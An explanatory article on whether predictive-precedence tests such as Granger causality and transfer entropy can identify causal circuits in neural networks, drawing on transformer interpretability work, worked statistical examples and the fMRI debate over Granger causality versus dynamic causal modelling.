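# Can predictive precedence in activations reveal causal circuits inside neural networks?

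## What is a circuit in a neural network, and why look for one by prediction?

A neural network is a long computation whose constants, called weights, are learned in training rather than set by a designer. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out what happens inside that computation. Most of them study transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and much of their work is looking for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, and of the connections among them, that together produce a given behaviour.

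Researchers usually find circuits by interfering with the network and watching what changes. Another approach, familiar from economics and brain research, is to record the system without interfering and test whether earlier values of one signal improve prediction of later values of another. That property is called predictive precedence, and the best-known test for it is Granger causality, which *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) classes as predictive rather than structural causation. Identifying a circuit means making a claim about structure, and how far predictive precedence can serve as evidence for such a claim is an open question.

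### One token's path through a transformer

Suppose a model is given the text "Mrs Tindall opened the letter. Mrs" and has to predict the next word. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this example, we treat each word as one token, and the token of interest is the second "Mrs".

A lookup table turns the token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which is also the source for the description that follows. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector kept at each token position. Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in.

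The first half of a layer consists of attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from earlier positions to the current one. A head computes a "query" from the vector at the current position and a "key" from the vector at each position it can draw on. Positions whose keys match the query well get a large weight. The head then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values", and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream. At the second "Mrs", a head might put nearly all its weight on "Tindall" and copy that name to the current position.

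The second half is a feed-forward layer (often "MLP", for multi-layer perceptron). It handles each position separately: it expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, the neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them, and projects the result back into the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, summarise the division of labour: heads mainly route information between positions, while feed-forward layers often transform it or retrieve facts. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer amounts to

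new stream = old stream + attention output + feed-forward output,

so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the sum of everything that earlier components have added. After the last layer a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the highest score marks the likeliest next token. If the model had no layers at all, its scores after "Mrs" would depend on "Mrs" alone, and the best it could do would be to approximate how often each word follows "Mrs" in general. "Tindall" wins only because some component carried it forward.

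An activation is a number, or vector of numbers, that a part of the network computes while processing an input. Unlike the weights, activations change from one input to the next.

Components communicate by adding to a shared vector, so whatever one writes stays available to all later ones unless some layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues describe "virtual weights" that link any two layers. The architecture therefore rules out few connections from earlier components to later ones. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Counting only heads and feed-forward layers, it contains 11,298 pairs in which the first component could feed the second. Finding a circuit requires identifying which of these links affect the model's output.

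### Circuits and features

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit in an image-classification network as a computational subgraph, a set of features together with the weighted edges between them in the original network. Work on language models has since tied the term to behaviour. In *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), a circuit is the subgraph causally responsible for a task, and the traditional test of membership is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and checking whether performance drops. Under the older definition, one could in principle read a circuit off the weights. The newer definition requires causation, so recordings of activations can provide evidence for a circuit but cannot establish one by themselves.

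A small, well-understood circuit makes the "Mrs Tindall" prediction. In the attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, a head in an early layer writes information about the previous token into each position, so the position of "Tindall" is marked as "preceded by Mrs". At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, attends mostly to positions with that mark and copies the token there into the prediction. Induction heads appear only in models with at least two attention layers, since the second step needs the output of the first.

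Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a capability, which researchers test over a whole dataset, from circuits that explain one answer to one prompt. Predictive methods mostly apply to the first kind, because a statistical prediction needs many recordings in which the signals vary.

Single neurons are often bad components for a circuit, though they are a natural choice, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in an image network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron that responds to five things feeds another that responds to five things, the one edge between them stands for 25 possible relations that nobody can examine separately.

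Sparse autoencoders are the usual remedy. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector h as a combination of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where z lists how strongly each dictionary entry is active and D rebuilds the vector from that list. The first term penalises bad reconstruction; the second penalises activity, and so pushes most entries of z to zero. A sparse autoencoder feature is one of these directions. It is active on few inputs and often has a readable meaning, such as words ending in "-self". The dictionary is itself an estimate, though. In a badly tuned one, Barez and colleagues report, 10 to 50 per cent of the entries may almost never activate, and others duplicate or absorb each other. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the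 Right Mediator*, class sparse autoencoders as a correlational method: the training objective rewards faithful reconstruction and contains nothing about what later layers do with a feature. A predictive link between two features inherits that uncertainty at both ends.

### Seeing and setting

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, described in *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*. A shop that sells toothpaste and dental floss can illustrate all three.

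At the level of association, a shopkeeper looks at receipts and finds that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. This is written P(y | x), the probability of y given that one sees x. At the level of intervention, the shopkeeper asks what will happen to floss sales if toothpaste doubles in price. This is written P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that somebody sets x. The shopkeeper can't answer this from old receipts alone. People may buy floss because they are already at the toothpaste shelf, or a dentist's warning may have led them to buy both, in which case the price of one has little to do with sales of the other. The dentist is a common driver, a third variable that makes one thing predict another even though neither affects the other. At the counterfactual level, the shopkeeper asks about one past event, such as whether a woman who bought both yesterday would have bought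 the floss if the toothpaste had cost twice as much.

We can use information from a higher level to answer questions at a lower one, but going in the other direction takes more than data. Data combined with sound assumptions about what can influence what will sometimes yield an interventional answer. For a neural network, we already have part of this knowledge, since Mueller and colleagues point out that the network's computation graph can be treated as the full causal graph from input to output.

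Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the levels to a model that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, an observer can decode refusal from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and refusal. If researchers overwrite those activations and the refusal rate changes, they have shown that the edit affects refusal on the prompts they tried. They have not shown that this is the refusal mechanism, or that it will hold up against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

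Anyone with a neural network's weights can rerun a prompt with a single activation changed and everything else as it was, which is impossible for past events such as a customer's visit to a shop. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless regard most counterfactual claims about language models as unverifiable without controlled supervision. Whether a claim can be tested seems to depend largely on how it is phrased. A rerun can show what would have happened if a particular attention head had output zero, but not what would have happened if the model had recognised the request as harmful, because nobody knows exactly which activation values that would involve.

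### What a positive answer could mean

Suppose component A comes before component B in the computation, and A's activation helps predict B's even after allowing for B's own earlier values. Does B's computation use A?

To test whether B uses A, we keep the input fixed, set A to another value, and see whether B changes. To test whether A feeds B directly, we also hold the components between them at their original values. A may predict B even if changing A has no effect on B, for instance when both respond to the same word in the prompt. B may also depend completely on a component that doesn't help predict it, because that component outputs nearly the same vector on every recorded input.

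Even a correct "yes" is ambiguous, and people who report circuits do not always say which of three claims they are making.

The weakest is *connection*, which means that B responds to A on the inputs in question. In the "Mrs Tindall" circuit, changing the early head's output would change where the later head attends.

A connection is *relevant* to a particular behaviour if the behaviour depends on it. For example, without the connection, the model would no longer predict "Tindall", or would predict it less confidently. Many real connections are not relevant to a given behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from brains and neural networks in which information is present but not used for the task. Researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals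 predict how people categorise the object. Language models also encode grammatical properties that their training task does not require.

Claiming an *algorithm* means claiming to know what A and B compute and how the steps fit together, well enough to predict what the circuit will do on an unfamiliar input. An example is "The early head marks each position with the preceding token, and the later head searches for the mark." Showing that a component is relevant does not establish such a claim. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one song region disrupts singing immediately, but the birds recover after permanent damage to it. The sudden silencing also disrupts downstream regions, so the immediate loss of song provides little evidence about what the silenced region computes. Similarly, when researchers ablate an attention head in a neural network, later components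 partly compensate.

Predictive precedence bears most directly on connection. Establishing relevance also requires examining the behaviour, and identifying an algorithm requires a hypothesis about the operation that the components perform.

### Why recordings are attractive

Neuroscientists turned to predictive methods partly because they can record only some neurons, with noise, and can seldom set a neuron to a chosen value. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, describes how many of these limits disappear in such networks. Researchers can record every neuron without noise, for as many inputs as they like, and can return to exactly the same neurons later. These recordings are close to ideal data for predictive methods.

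The same essay lists easy intervention as another advantage of artificial networks. Brain researchers had good reason to rely on observation because intervening was difficult, but that reason mostly disappears here, so the case for observation has to rest on saving computation. The simplest way to test candidate connections is to intervene on each one separately. This is tedious but possible for the 11,298 pairs in GPT-2 small. It is impractical for sparse autoencoder features, since a dictionary of 29,000 features at each of two neighbouring layers gives more than 800 million pairs. By contrast, a single pass through the network records every activation for an input, and the analyst can reuse the recordings for any pair.

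*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, a method that fits each component's activation as a weighted sum of the activations of earlier components, with a penalty that drives most of the weights to zero. The connections with nonzero weights form the circuit. The method is related to the Granger approach but not strictly an instance of it, because it takes direction from the order of the layers and makes no comparison with a component's own past. On 17 test cases with known circuits, CircuitLasso's circuits needed an average of 3.16 edge corrections to match the known ones, compared with 2.98 for the best intervention-based method. CircuitLasso took 16.3 seconds per case, while the other method took 49.1.

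A threefold saving is useful but hardly decisive. It is only threefold because the competing method already uses gradients to estimate the effects of many interventions at once. The gap is wider for sparse autoencoder features. In an experiment on removing gender bias from a classifier of professions, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters, compared with 908 seconds for an intervention-based method.

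One of the circuits that Yin and colleagues drew for GPT-2 small includes a link they call spurious, from a "hunger/thirst" feature in layer 11 to a "-self" feature in layer 12. They suspect that the two kinds of word just tend to appear in the same sentences. Setting the layer-11 feature to zero and recomputing layer 12 would show whether the later feature depends on the earlier one, but this requires one more run of the network per sentence.

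## How do Granger causality and transfer entropy work?

Both tests grew out of a paper published in 1956 by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who proposed that one series has a causal influence on another if its past helps to predict the other. Wiener gave no practical way to check this on data. The economist Clive Granger supplied one in the 1960s, after reading Wiener's paper while studying how pairs of economic series move together, as Hendry and Teräsvirta recount in their memoir *Clive Granger* (2013).

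### Granger's definition

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, began with an ideal predictor that has all the information in the universe up to the previous moment. Take one series, X, out of that information. If the best prediction of Y now has a larger error variance, X causes Y. Writing U for all the information, the condition is

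σ²(Y | U) < σ²(Y | U − X).

Granger's definition uses only past values to predict Y, because he assumed that the future cannot cause the past. X must also contain information that helps predict Y and that nothing else in U contains.

Nobody has U, and Granger called its use the "one completely unreal aspect" of the definition. To make the definition testable, he replaced U with a chosen set of recorded series, D, and the ideal predictor with the best linear one. He called the result "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D". This is much narrower than the name "Granger causality" suggests. It relates two series given the others in D, and changing those others can change the answer. Hendry and Teräsvirta make the same point about economics, where adding variables can reverse a finding in either direction.

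### Running the test

Suppose we have recorded X and Y at n moments. The first step is to fit a reduced model, which predicts Y from its own last p values:

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + aₚY(t−p) + e(t).

The second step is to fit a full model, which also includes the last q values of X:

Y(t) = a′₁Y(t−1) + … + a′ₚY(t−p) + b₁X(t−1) + … + b_qX(t−q) + e′(t).

The residuals e and e′ are the parts of Y that each model fails to predict. The Granger score compares their variances:

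F = ln( var(e) / var(e′) ).

The full model can't fit worse than the reduced one, because setting every b to zero gives the reduced model. F is therefore never negative, and it is zero when X's past doesn't improve the fit. An F of 0.1 means that leaving out X's past makes the residual variance about 10.5 per cent larger. To test the opposite direction, we swap X and Y and repeat the steps.

The analyst has to choose p and q. In *Granger Causality*, a tutorial for neuroscientists, Ding, Chen and Bressler recommend picking the number of lags that minimises a criterion that increases with the size of the residuals and the number of coefficients. They then check that the residuals have no pattern over time, since a pattern would mean the model had missed something predictable.

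F is slightly above zero even for unrelated series, because extra predictors always fit a little of the noise. In long recordings, if X adds nothing to the prediction, n × F approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are lags of X. With one lag, n × F above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

Shuffled data can provide a threshold instead. Ding and colleagues, who had recordings from monkeys over many repeated trials, shuffled the order of the trials separately for each recording site 500 times and recomputed the scores each time. This breaks the pairing between sites but keeps the time course within each trial intact. Shuffling individual time points is easier but usually wrong. Yuan and Shou (2022), in *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, tried it in a correlation test on simulated populations that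 had no connection with each other. The test should have found a relationship in 5 per cent of cases but found one in 30 to 92 per cent, because each population's size depended on its size a moment earlier and shuffling destroyed this dependence.

Granger wanted a stricter procedure that compares how well the two models forecast data not used to estimate them. According to Hendry and Teräsvirta, he was disappointed that most users compared only how well the models fitted the estimation data. In *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) compared forecasts to test for causality between total advertising and total consumer spending. They could not reject the hypothesis that advertising has no causal effect on spending, and found some evidence that spending may cause advertising.

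### A true link and a false one

In the first of two small examples, X really does influence Y:

Y(t) = 0.5Y(t−1) + 0.4X(t−1) + noise.

X takes a fresh random value at every step, and both X and the noise have a variance of 1. The full model can predict everything except the noise, so its residual variance is 1. The reduced model also can't predict the term 0.4X(t−1), because Y's past holds no information about it. That term has a variance of 0.4² = 0.16, so the reduced model's residual variance is 1.16. The score is F = ln 1.16, or about 0.15. With 100 time steps, n × F would be around 15, far above the threshold of 3.84.

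In the second example, X has no influence on Y. A third series, Z, drives both, and reaches X one step earlier:

X(t) = Z(t−1) + noise,
Y(t) = Z(t−2) + noise.

Z and the two noise terms are all independent from step to step, each with a variance of 1. Y's own past doesn't help predict Y, so the reduced model's residual variance is Y's full variance of 2. Adding X's past helps because X(t−1) equals Z(t−2) plus noise, and Z(t−2) is also a component of Y(t). Since half of X's variance is noise, X(t−1) explains half of the variance of Z(t−2), and the residual variance falls to 1.5. The score is F = ln(2/1.5), or about 0.29.

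The false link therefore scores almost twice as high as the true one. It is also more significant, with n × F around 29 for 100 time steps, and a longer recording would increase its significance further. The score from Y to X is zero because Z reaches X before it reaches Y. An analyst who recorded only X and Y would find a strong one-way link from X to Y, even though setting X to any value would leave Y unchanged.

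### Adding other signals

The usual remedy is conditional Granger causality. We include Z's past in both models, so that X gets credit only for what it adds to Y's past and Z's past together:

F(X→Y | Z) = ln( residual variance without X / residual variance with X ).

In the common-driver example, Z(t−2) already provides everything predictable about Y(t). Both residual variances are 1, and the score drops to zero.

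This works only if the models include enough lags of Z and the recording of Z is accurate. With a single lag, the models contain Z(t−1) but not Z(t−2), and the false score stays at 0.29. With enough lags but measurement noise of variance 1 in the recording of Z, the score falls only to 0.12, because X still carries some information about Z that the noisy recording lacks. An analyst could therefore record the common driver, condition on it and still report a false link from X to Y.

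Conditioning can also separate direct links from indirect ones. In one of their monkeys, Ding and colleagues found that activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, predicted activity in a parietal region called 7a. When they conditioned on a neighbouring region, 7b, the score was no longer significant. This agrees with the anatomy, which has known projections from the touch area to 7b and from 7b to 7a, but none directly from the touch area to 7a.

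For larger networks, *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) examines branching trees in which each signal influences those one level below. Without appropriate conditioning, transfer entropy infers many links that the tree does not contain. Conditioning on every signal, however, requires large models. With 100 signals and five lags of each, every full model has 500 coefficients to estimate, and Yuan and Shou warn that such a regression may miss many true interactions. One response is to penalise nonzero coefficients, as CircuitLasso does. Near-duplicate signals are harder to deal with, because neither adds much once the other is in the model. Both may therefore fail the test, even if one of them is the real cause.

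### Transfer entropy

Linear regression can miss a relationship completely. Suppose Y(t) is the square of X(t−1) plus noise, and X is equally likely to be positive or negative. Large values of Y follow both large positive and large negative values of X, so the best straight line through the data is flat and F is zero.

The physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced a measure without this limitation in 2000. It is based on entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69 nats (the same amount is one bit), while the result for a two-headed coin has none. Researchers already used mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another. But mutual information is the same in both directions, and two series can share information merely because they have a common history. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information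 Transfer*, proposed transfer entropy, which takes account of how each system changes over time and gives a separate value for each direction:

T(X→Y) = H(Y(t) | Y's past) − H(Y(t) | Y's past and X's past).

This is the uncertainty about Y's present that remains when we know Y's past, minus the uncertainty that remains when we also know X's past. Equivalently, it is the conditional mutual information between X's past and Y's present, given Y's past. If X is a series of fair coin tosses and Y repeats each result one step later, T(X→Y) is 0.69 nats and T(Y→X) is zero. In the squaring example, T(X→Y) is positive. As with F, we can account for a third signal by conditioning both terms on its past as well.

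The formula has the same shape as the Granger score, with uncertainty in place of squared error. For Gaussian variables, meaning that the values at all times jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution, the two measures are equivalent. A Gaussian variable with variance v has an entropy of ½ ln(2πe·v). When we subtract one such entropy from another, the constants cancel and leave

T = ½ ln( var(e) / var(e′) ) = F/2.

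*Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2009) proves this in general, including for groups of signals and with conditioning. If the two worked examples are Gaussian, the true link has a transfer entropy of about 0.07 nats and the false one about 0.14. Switching to transfer entropy therefore doesn't solve the common-driver problem. It doesn't help with nonlinearity here either, because linear regressions already capture the whole difference in entropy when the data are Gaussian, as *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) explains.

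For other data, transfer entropy can detect relationships that F misses, but it needs many more observations. To calculate it directly, we have to estimate how often each combination of present and past values occurs. If X and Y can each be on or off, and we use five past values of each, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations. If each can take ten values, there are 100 billion. *Information-theoretic analysis of the directional influence between cellular processes* (2017) notes that this growth makes long histories impractical.

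Significance is also harder to judge. In 2009, Barnett and colleagues knew of no general result for how estimates of transfer entropy vary by chance, so researchers usually set a threshold using simulated or shuffled series. Yuan and Shou point out that the standard ways of producing these series test whether X and Y are independent. Two series can be dependent even when X's past adds no information about Y beyond what Y's own past provides, so rejecting independence is not enough to show transfer entropy from X to Y. More recent procedures address this problem.

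### What the tests assume

Leaving out a relevant signal is the best-known way to get a wrong answer, and Granger's 1969 paper warned that it could produce "spurious causality". Several other assumptions matter about as much.

Sampling too slowly can weaken or hide a real link. Suppose an analyst records the true-link example only at every second step. X(t−1) is then missing from the data, and X(t−2) affects Y(t) only through Y(t−1), with a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The two residual variances become 1.45 and 1.41, and F falls from 0.15 to 0.03. If Y had no memory of its own, the link would disappear. Granger showed that slow sampling can also make a delayed influence look simultaneous and a one-way influence look like feedback.

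The recording also has to be accurate. Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2016) analyse how added noise can induce Granger causality. Yuan and Shou simulated two species, only one of which affected the other. Measurement noise made the test miss the true link in some runs and report a false one in others. A delay between a signal and its recording can also cause errors. This is a particular worry in brain imaging, where scanners pick up slow changes in blood flow.

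The series must contain some randomness. Granger wrote that his theory is "not relevant for nonstochastic variables". If Y's own past predicts it perfectly, no other series can improve the prediction, even one that causes Y. This makes the theory difficult to apply to a network that always computes the same output from the same input.

Finally, the statistical model has to suit the data. The standard test assumes that the relationships are linear and that the series are stationary, so that properties such as their mean and variance stay the same over time. Researchers have known about the danger of ignoring stationarity since the statistician Udny Yule wrote about "nonsense correlations" in 1926. Yule studied random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step, so the series drifts without returning to a fixed average. Hendry and Teräsvirta report that a conventional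 test at the 5 per cent level finds a connection between two unrelated random walks more than 70 per cent of the time.

### From prediction to intervention

Even if all these assumptions hold, a positive score may not be enough to infer what would happen if somebody changed X. Yuan and Shou define causation by the response to such a change, and they name two further assumptions that connect causation to patterns in recordings.

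One is the causal Markov condition, which lets us draw causal conclusions from dependence between two variables. Roughly, it means that once we fix a variable's direct causes, the variable depends on nothing except its own effects. Suppose we have recorded every common cause without error, and no influence acts within a single time step. If Y(t) still depends on X's past after we condition on the past of everything else, the only remaining explanation is a direct link from X to Y.

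We need the second assumption, faithfulness, to draw a conclusion from a score of zero. Under faithfulness, two variables are independent in the data only if they have no causal connection, never because of exact cancellation or redundancy. If X is a perfect copy of another recorded signal, faithfulness fails, and X can have a strong influence even when its score is zero.

A purely observational test can therefore identify direct causes correctly under certain conditions. These are demanding, and recordings alone can't confirm the most important one, that no common cause is missing. Even when the conditions hold, the test shows only that some change to X would alter Y, not how large the change must be. If the influence of X has reached a ceiling, for example, raising X further may do nothing. Barnett and colleagues recommend Granger causality as a practical tool for neuroscience, but they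 still hold that only perturbing a system can identify its physical causal structure unambiguously.

### Effect or mechanism?

Even when X influences Y, it isn't clear what the size of F measures. In a 2011 paper on neural connectivity, Hu, Dai and colleagues argued that Granger causality fails to capture how strongly one series influences another. They simulated systems from known equations and found that the scores didn't consistently follow the relative sizes of the equations' coefficients. They proposed an alternative, "new causality", which compares the coefficients directly.

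Barrett and Barnett (2013), in *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*, replied that the disagreement was essentially about words. The coefficients describe the mechanism that generates the data, while Granger causality measures an effect, which they define as the reduction in prediction error from taking X into account. In neuroscientists' terms, they class it as a measure of directed functional connectivity, which concerns statistical dependence, rather than effective connectivity, which concerns the influence one region exerts on another.

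They also preferred their kind of measure because F stays the same when we rescale X or add a multiple of Y to it. Recording X in millivolts instead of volts makes its coefficient a thousand times smaller, although the system hasn't changed. Adding a multiple of Y to X also changes the coefficients, but not F, because the models already include Y's past. Since the coefficients change and F doesn't, no single number can measure both mechanism and effect.

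The sharpest disagreement is about a system of two signals in which the past of the first completely determines the second. The Granger score from the second to the first is zero, even though the second appears in the equation for the first. Hu and Dai's group considered this a plain failure, but Barrett and Barnett considered it correct because the second signal is redundant and has no independent influence.

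However, "effect" more commonly means what happens when somebody intervenes. Aalen, Røysland and colleagues (2012), in *Causality, mediation and time*, give the example that people knew what eating poisonous mushrooms would do long before anyone knew how the poison worked. The redundant signal does have an effect in this sense, because setting it to a different value would change the first signal at the next step. Barrett and Barnett are right about what Granger causality was designed to measure, but leaving out this link is still an error for anyone trying to find a circuit.

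Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, work out how far the predictive score falls below the response to a perturbation. They consider a linear system in which X influences Y with coefficient b and one step of history is enough. Their measure of the response, R, is the variance that X's fluctuations produce in Y at the next step, divided by the variance of Y's noise. They show that

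e^F − 1 = R(1 − ρ²), where R = b² var(X) / var(noise),

and ρ is the correlation between X and Y at the same moment. The left-hand side is the proportional increase in prediction error when we leave X out. The more closely X and Y move together, the more of X's influence the reduced model can reconstruct from Y's own past, and the less credit X receives.

In the true-link example, ρ is zero, and both sides equal 0.16. If X instead changes slowly, with each value equal to 0.9 times the previous one plus a little noise, and its variance is still 1, then the coefficient stays at 0.4 and R at 0.16, but ρ² rises to about 0.23. With one lag of each signal, the predictive score F falls from 0.15 to 0.12, even though the mechanism and the response to a perturbation are unchanged.

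Conditioning on more signals widens the gap if we hold the full model fixed. Cattafesta and colleagues fitted their model to brain scans of ten people at rest, dividing each brain into 80 regions. The Granger measure was 39 per cent below the estimated response when they conditioned only on the receiving region, and 73 per cent below it when they conditioned on all the other regions too. The response is itself a prediction from the fitted model, because nobody perturbed these brains. Still, the result shows a trade-off, since conditioning on more signals to remove false links also weakens the scores of true ones.

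When Z is missing from the recording, neither the corrected score nor the coefficient that Hu and Dai's group preferred can distinguish the two worked examples. The regression gives X a coefficient of 0.5 in the common-driver example, compared with 0.4 for the true link, and R is 0.33 compared with 0.16.

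## Why did brain imaging researchers disagree about it?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks activity across the whole brain without surgery. Once researchers could see which regions became active during a task, they wanted to know which regions influenced which. Roebroeck, Formisano and Goebel (2005), in *Mapping directed influence*, proposed Granger causality for this purpose. The alternatives required the analyst to pick a few regions and specify the connections between them beforehand, and leaving out a region that started or relayed the activity could lead to false conclusions. A Granger test doesn't require specifying connections in advance, so researchers could apply it across the whole brain. The argument that followed was largely about whether the resulting maps showed influence between neurons or just differences in blood supply.

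### What the scanner records

Active neurons use oxygen, and nearby vessels respond by bringing in more blood. fMRI usually measures the resulting change in blood oxygen, called the BOLD (blood-oxygen-level-dependent) signal. This response peaks 3 to 6 seconds after the neurons fire, according to *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging* (Bielczyk, Uithol and colleagues, 2019), a review of causal methods. The delay varies between people, between regions of the same brain, and over time.

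Scanners typically take one picture of the brain every one to three seconds, but signals pass between regions much faster. A lag of 50 milliseconds is towards the upper end of the usual range, according to *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series* (Sanchez-Romero, Ramsey and colleagues, 2019). A Granger test on fMRI therefore has to detect a lead of 50 milliseconds or less in signals that trail neural activity by seconds, and that delay can differ between regions by half a second or more.

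A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose region A drives region B. A's neural activity, a(t), takes a fresh random value every second, with a variance of 1. B copies the value within 50 milliseconds and adds noise, also with a variance of 1. We scan once a second. A's blood response arrives 5 seconds after the activity and B's arrives after 4 seconds, so the recordings are

A's signal at time t = a(t−5),
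B's signal at time t = a(t−4) + noise.

One second earlier, B's signal was a(t−5) plus noise, and a(t−5) is the current value of A's signal. A's own past doesn't help predict A, so the reduced model, which uses only that past, has a residual variance of 1. Adding B's past halves the variance, which gives a Granger score of ln 2, or about 0.69, from B to A, the wrong direction. The score from A to B is zero because every value appears in B's signal before it appears in A's.

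If we swap the two delays, the score is 0.69 from A to B and zero the other way, which is correct only by luck. If the delays are equal, both scores are zero. The neural link is the same in all three cases.

This example treats the blood response as a pure delay. A real response builds gradually and then fades, and this difference became important later in the dispute.

### Rats with a known driver

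To find out whether such reversals happen in practice, researchers needed a brain whose driver they already knew. *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI* (David, Guillemain and colleagues, 2008) used a strain of rats with absence epilepsy, which causes brief seizures without convulsions. At rest, these rats have about one seizure a minute, each lasting 20 seconds on average. Earlier electrode recordings had traced the seizures to the part of the somatosensory cortex that handles touch on the face.

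The team scanned six rats every three seconds while recording their brain waves. They used an injected contrast agent to measure blood volume rather than blood oxygen, but blood volume also responds slowly. In five other rats, they implanted electrodes in the face area of the cortex and in two deep structures that researchers had linked to these seizures, the thalamus and the striatum. The electrodes took 2,000 readings a second. On average, the first spike peaked in the cortex 5.5 milliseconds before it did in the thalamus and 10 milliseconds before the striatum, although in one rat the thalamus was ahead by 2.2 milliseconds. In a second analysis, of how the signals synchronised, the team also identified the cortex as the driver of both other regions.

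The cortex had the slowest blood response, with a half-width of 21 seconds, compared with 8.5 in the striatum and 7 in the thalamus. David and colleagues calculated Granger scores from the raw fMRI signals. They then estimated each region's blood response, mathematically reversed its effect (deconvolution) and calculated the scores again. Each number in the table is a net score, the score in the stated direction minus the score in the opposite direction.

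| Pair | Electrodes | Granger, raw fMRI | Granger, after deconvolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex and striatum | Cortex drives | Striatum drives (0.047) | Cortex drives (0.017) |
| Cortex and thalamus | Cortex drives | No direction (0.000) | Cortex drives (0.032) |
| Striatum and thalamus | No consistent direction | Striatum drives (0.011) | Striatum drives (0.010) |

According to the raw scores, the striatum drove the whole network. Deconvolution only partly corrected this, because it left a link from striatum to thalamus that the electrode recordings did not support. The corrected result was also fairly weak, since two of its three links were only just significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.038 and 0.046) and the scores varied between animals.

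The rats may also be an extreme case. The response in their cortex was abnormally slow, apparently because the normal feedback control of blood flow had nearly stopped working there. A healthy brain might show smaller differences between regions. But the true lead was only 5 to 10 milliseconds, so even much smaller differences could have hidden it.

### Modelling the blood response

David and colleagues also tried dynamic causal modelling (DCM), which includes the blood response in the model instead of removing it first. Apart from a constant that sets the speed, the basic version for fMRI is

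dz/dt = Az + Cu,
y = g(z, θ) + noise.

Here z is the neural activity in each region, which nobody observes directly. The matrix A contains the connection strengths, u is the outside input, such as a flash of light, and C specifies which regions receive it. The function g converts neural activity into the recorded signal y, using blood-response parameters θ that can differ between regions.

The analyst proposes several wiring diagrams, each allowing different connections in A, and fits each one to the recordings. The analyst then compares the diagrams by their "model evidence", the probability of the data given the model. A closer fit raises the evidence, and extra complexity lowers it.

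Models with the cortex as the driver had the most evidence across the rats overall, and also in each rat when the team pooled models that shared a driver. In two rats, the best single model had the striatum as the driver, but in one of them its advantage was too small to be conclusive. DCM gave more consistent results across animals than Granger causality. But since Granger causality also identified the cortex after deconvolution, the experiment is better evidence for modelling the blood response than for choosing DCM.

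### The exchange over the rat study

Karl Friston, one of the creators of DCM, wrote a commentary for non-specialists on the rat study, *Causal Modelling and Brain Connectivity in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2009). Roebroeck, Formisano and Goebel replied with *The identification of interacting networks in the brain using fMRI* (2011). They understood David's group and Friston to mean that nobody should use temporal precedence or Granger causality to study connectivity with fMRI. Friston answered in *Dynamic causal modeling and Granger causality* (2011) that he had not meant to convey this, and apologised for his "superficial and dismissive treatment" of the method.

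Roebroeck's group also criticised DCM, partly because its models contain only a few regions, so an apparent influence between two of them may really come from a region the analyst left out. Friston replied that a connection in DCM represents the total influence of one region on another, including any that passes through omitted regions. This is a good answer if the omitted region relays the influence, but not if it drives both regions. Friston suggested letting the outside inputs u stand in for missing regions, which presumably requires knowing roughly when those regions are active.

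DCM can also include a region that nobody recorded. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (Friston, Moran and Seth, 2013) describes two analyses of brain waves during loss of consciousness under anaesthesia. The Granger analysis showed increased influence between two cortical regions. In the DCM analysis, a model with an unrecorded source in the thalamus did better than models with only the recorded cortical regions. But allowing hidden regions greatly increases the number of possible models, and Friston and colleagues list choosing which ones to compare as an unsolved problem.

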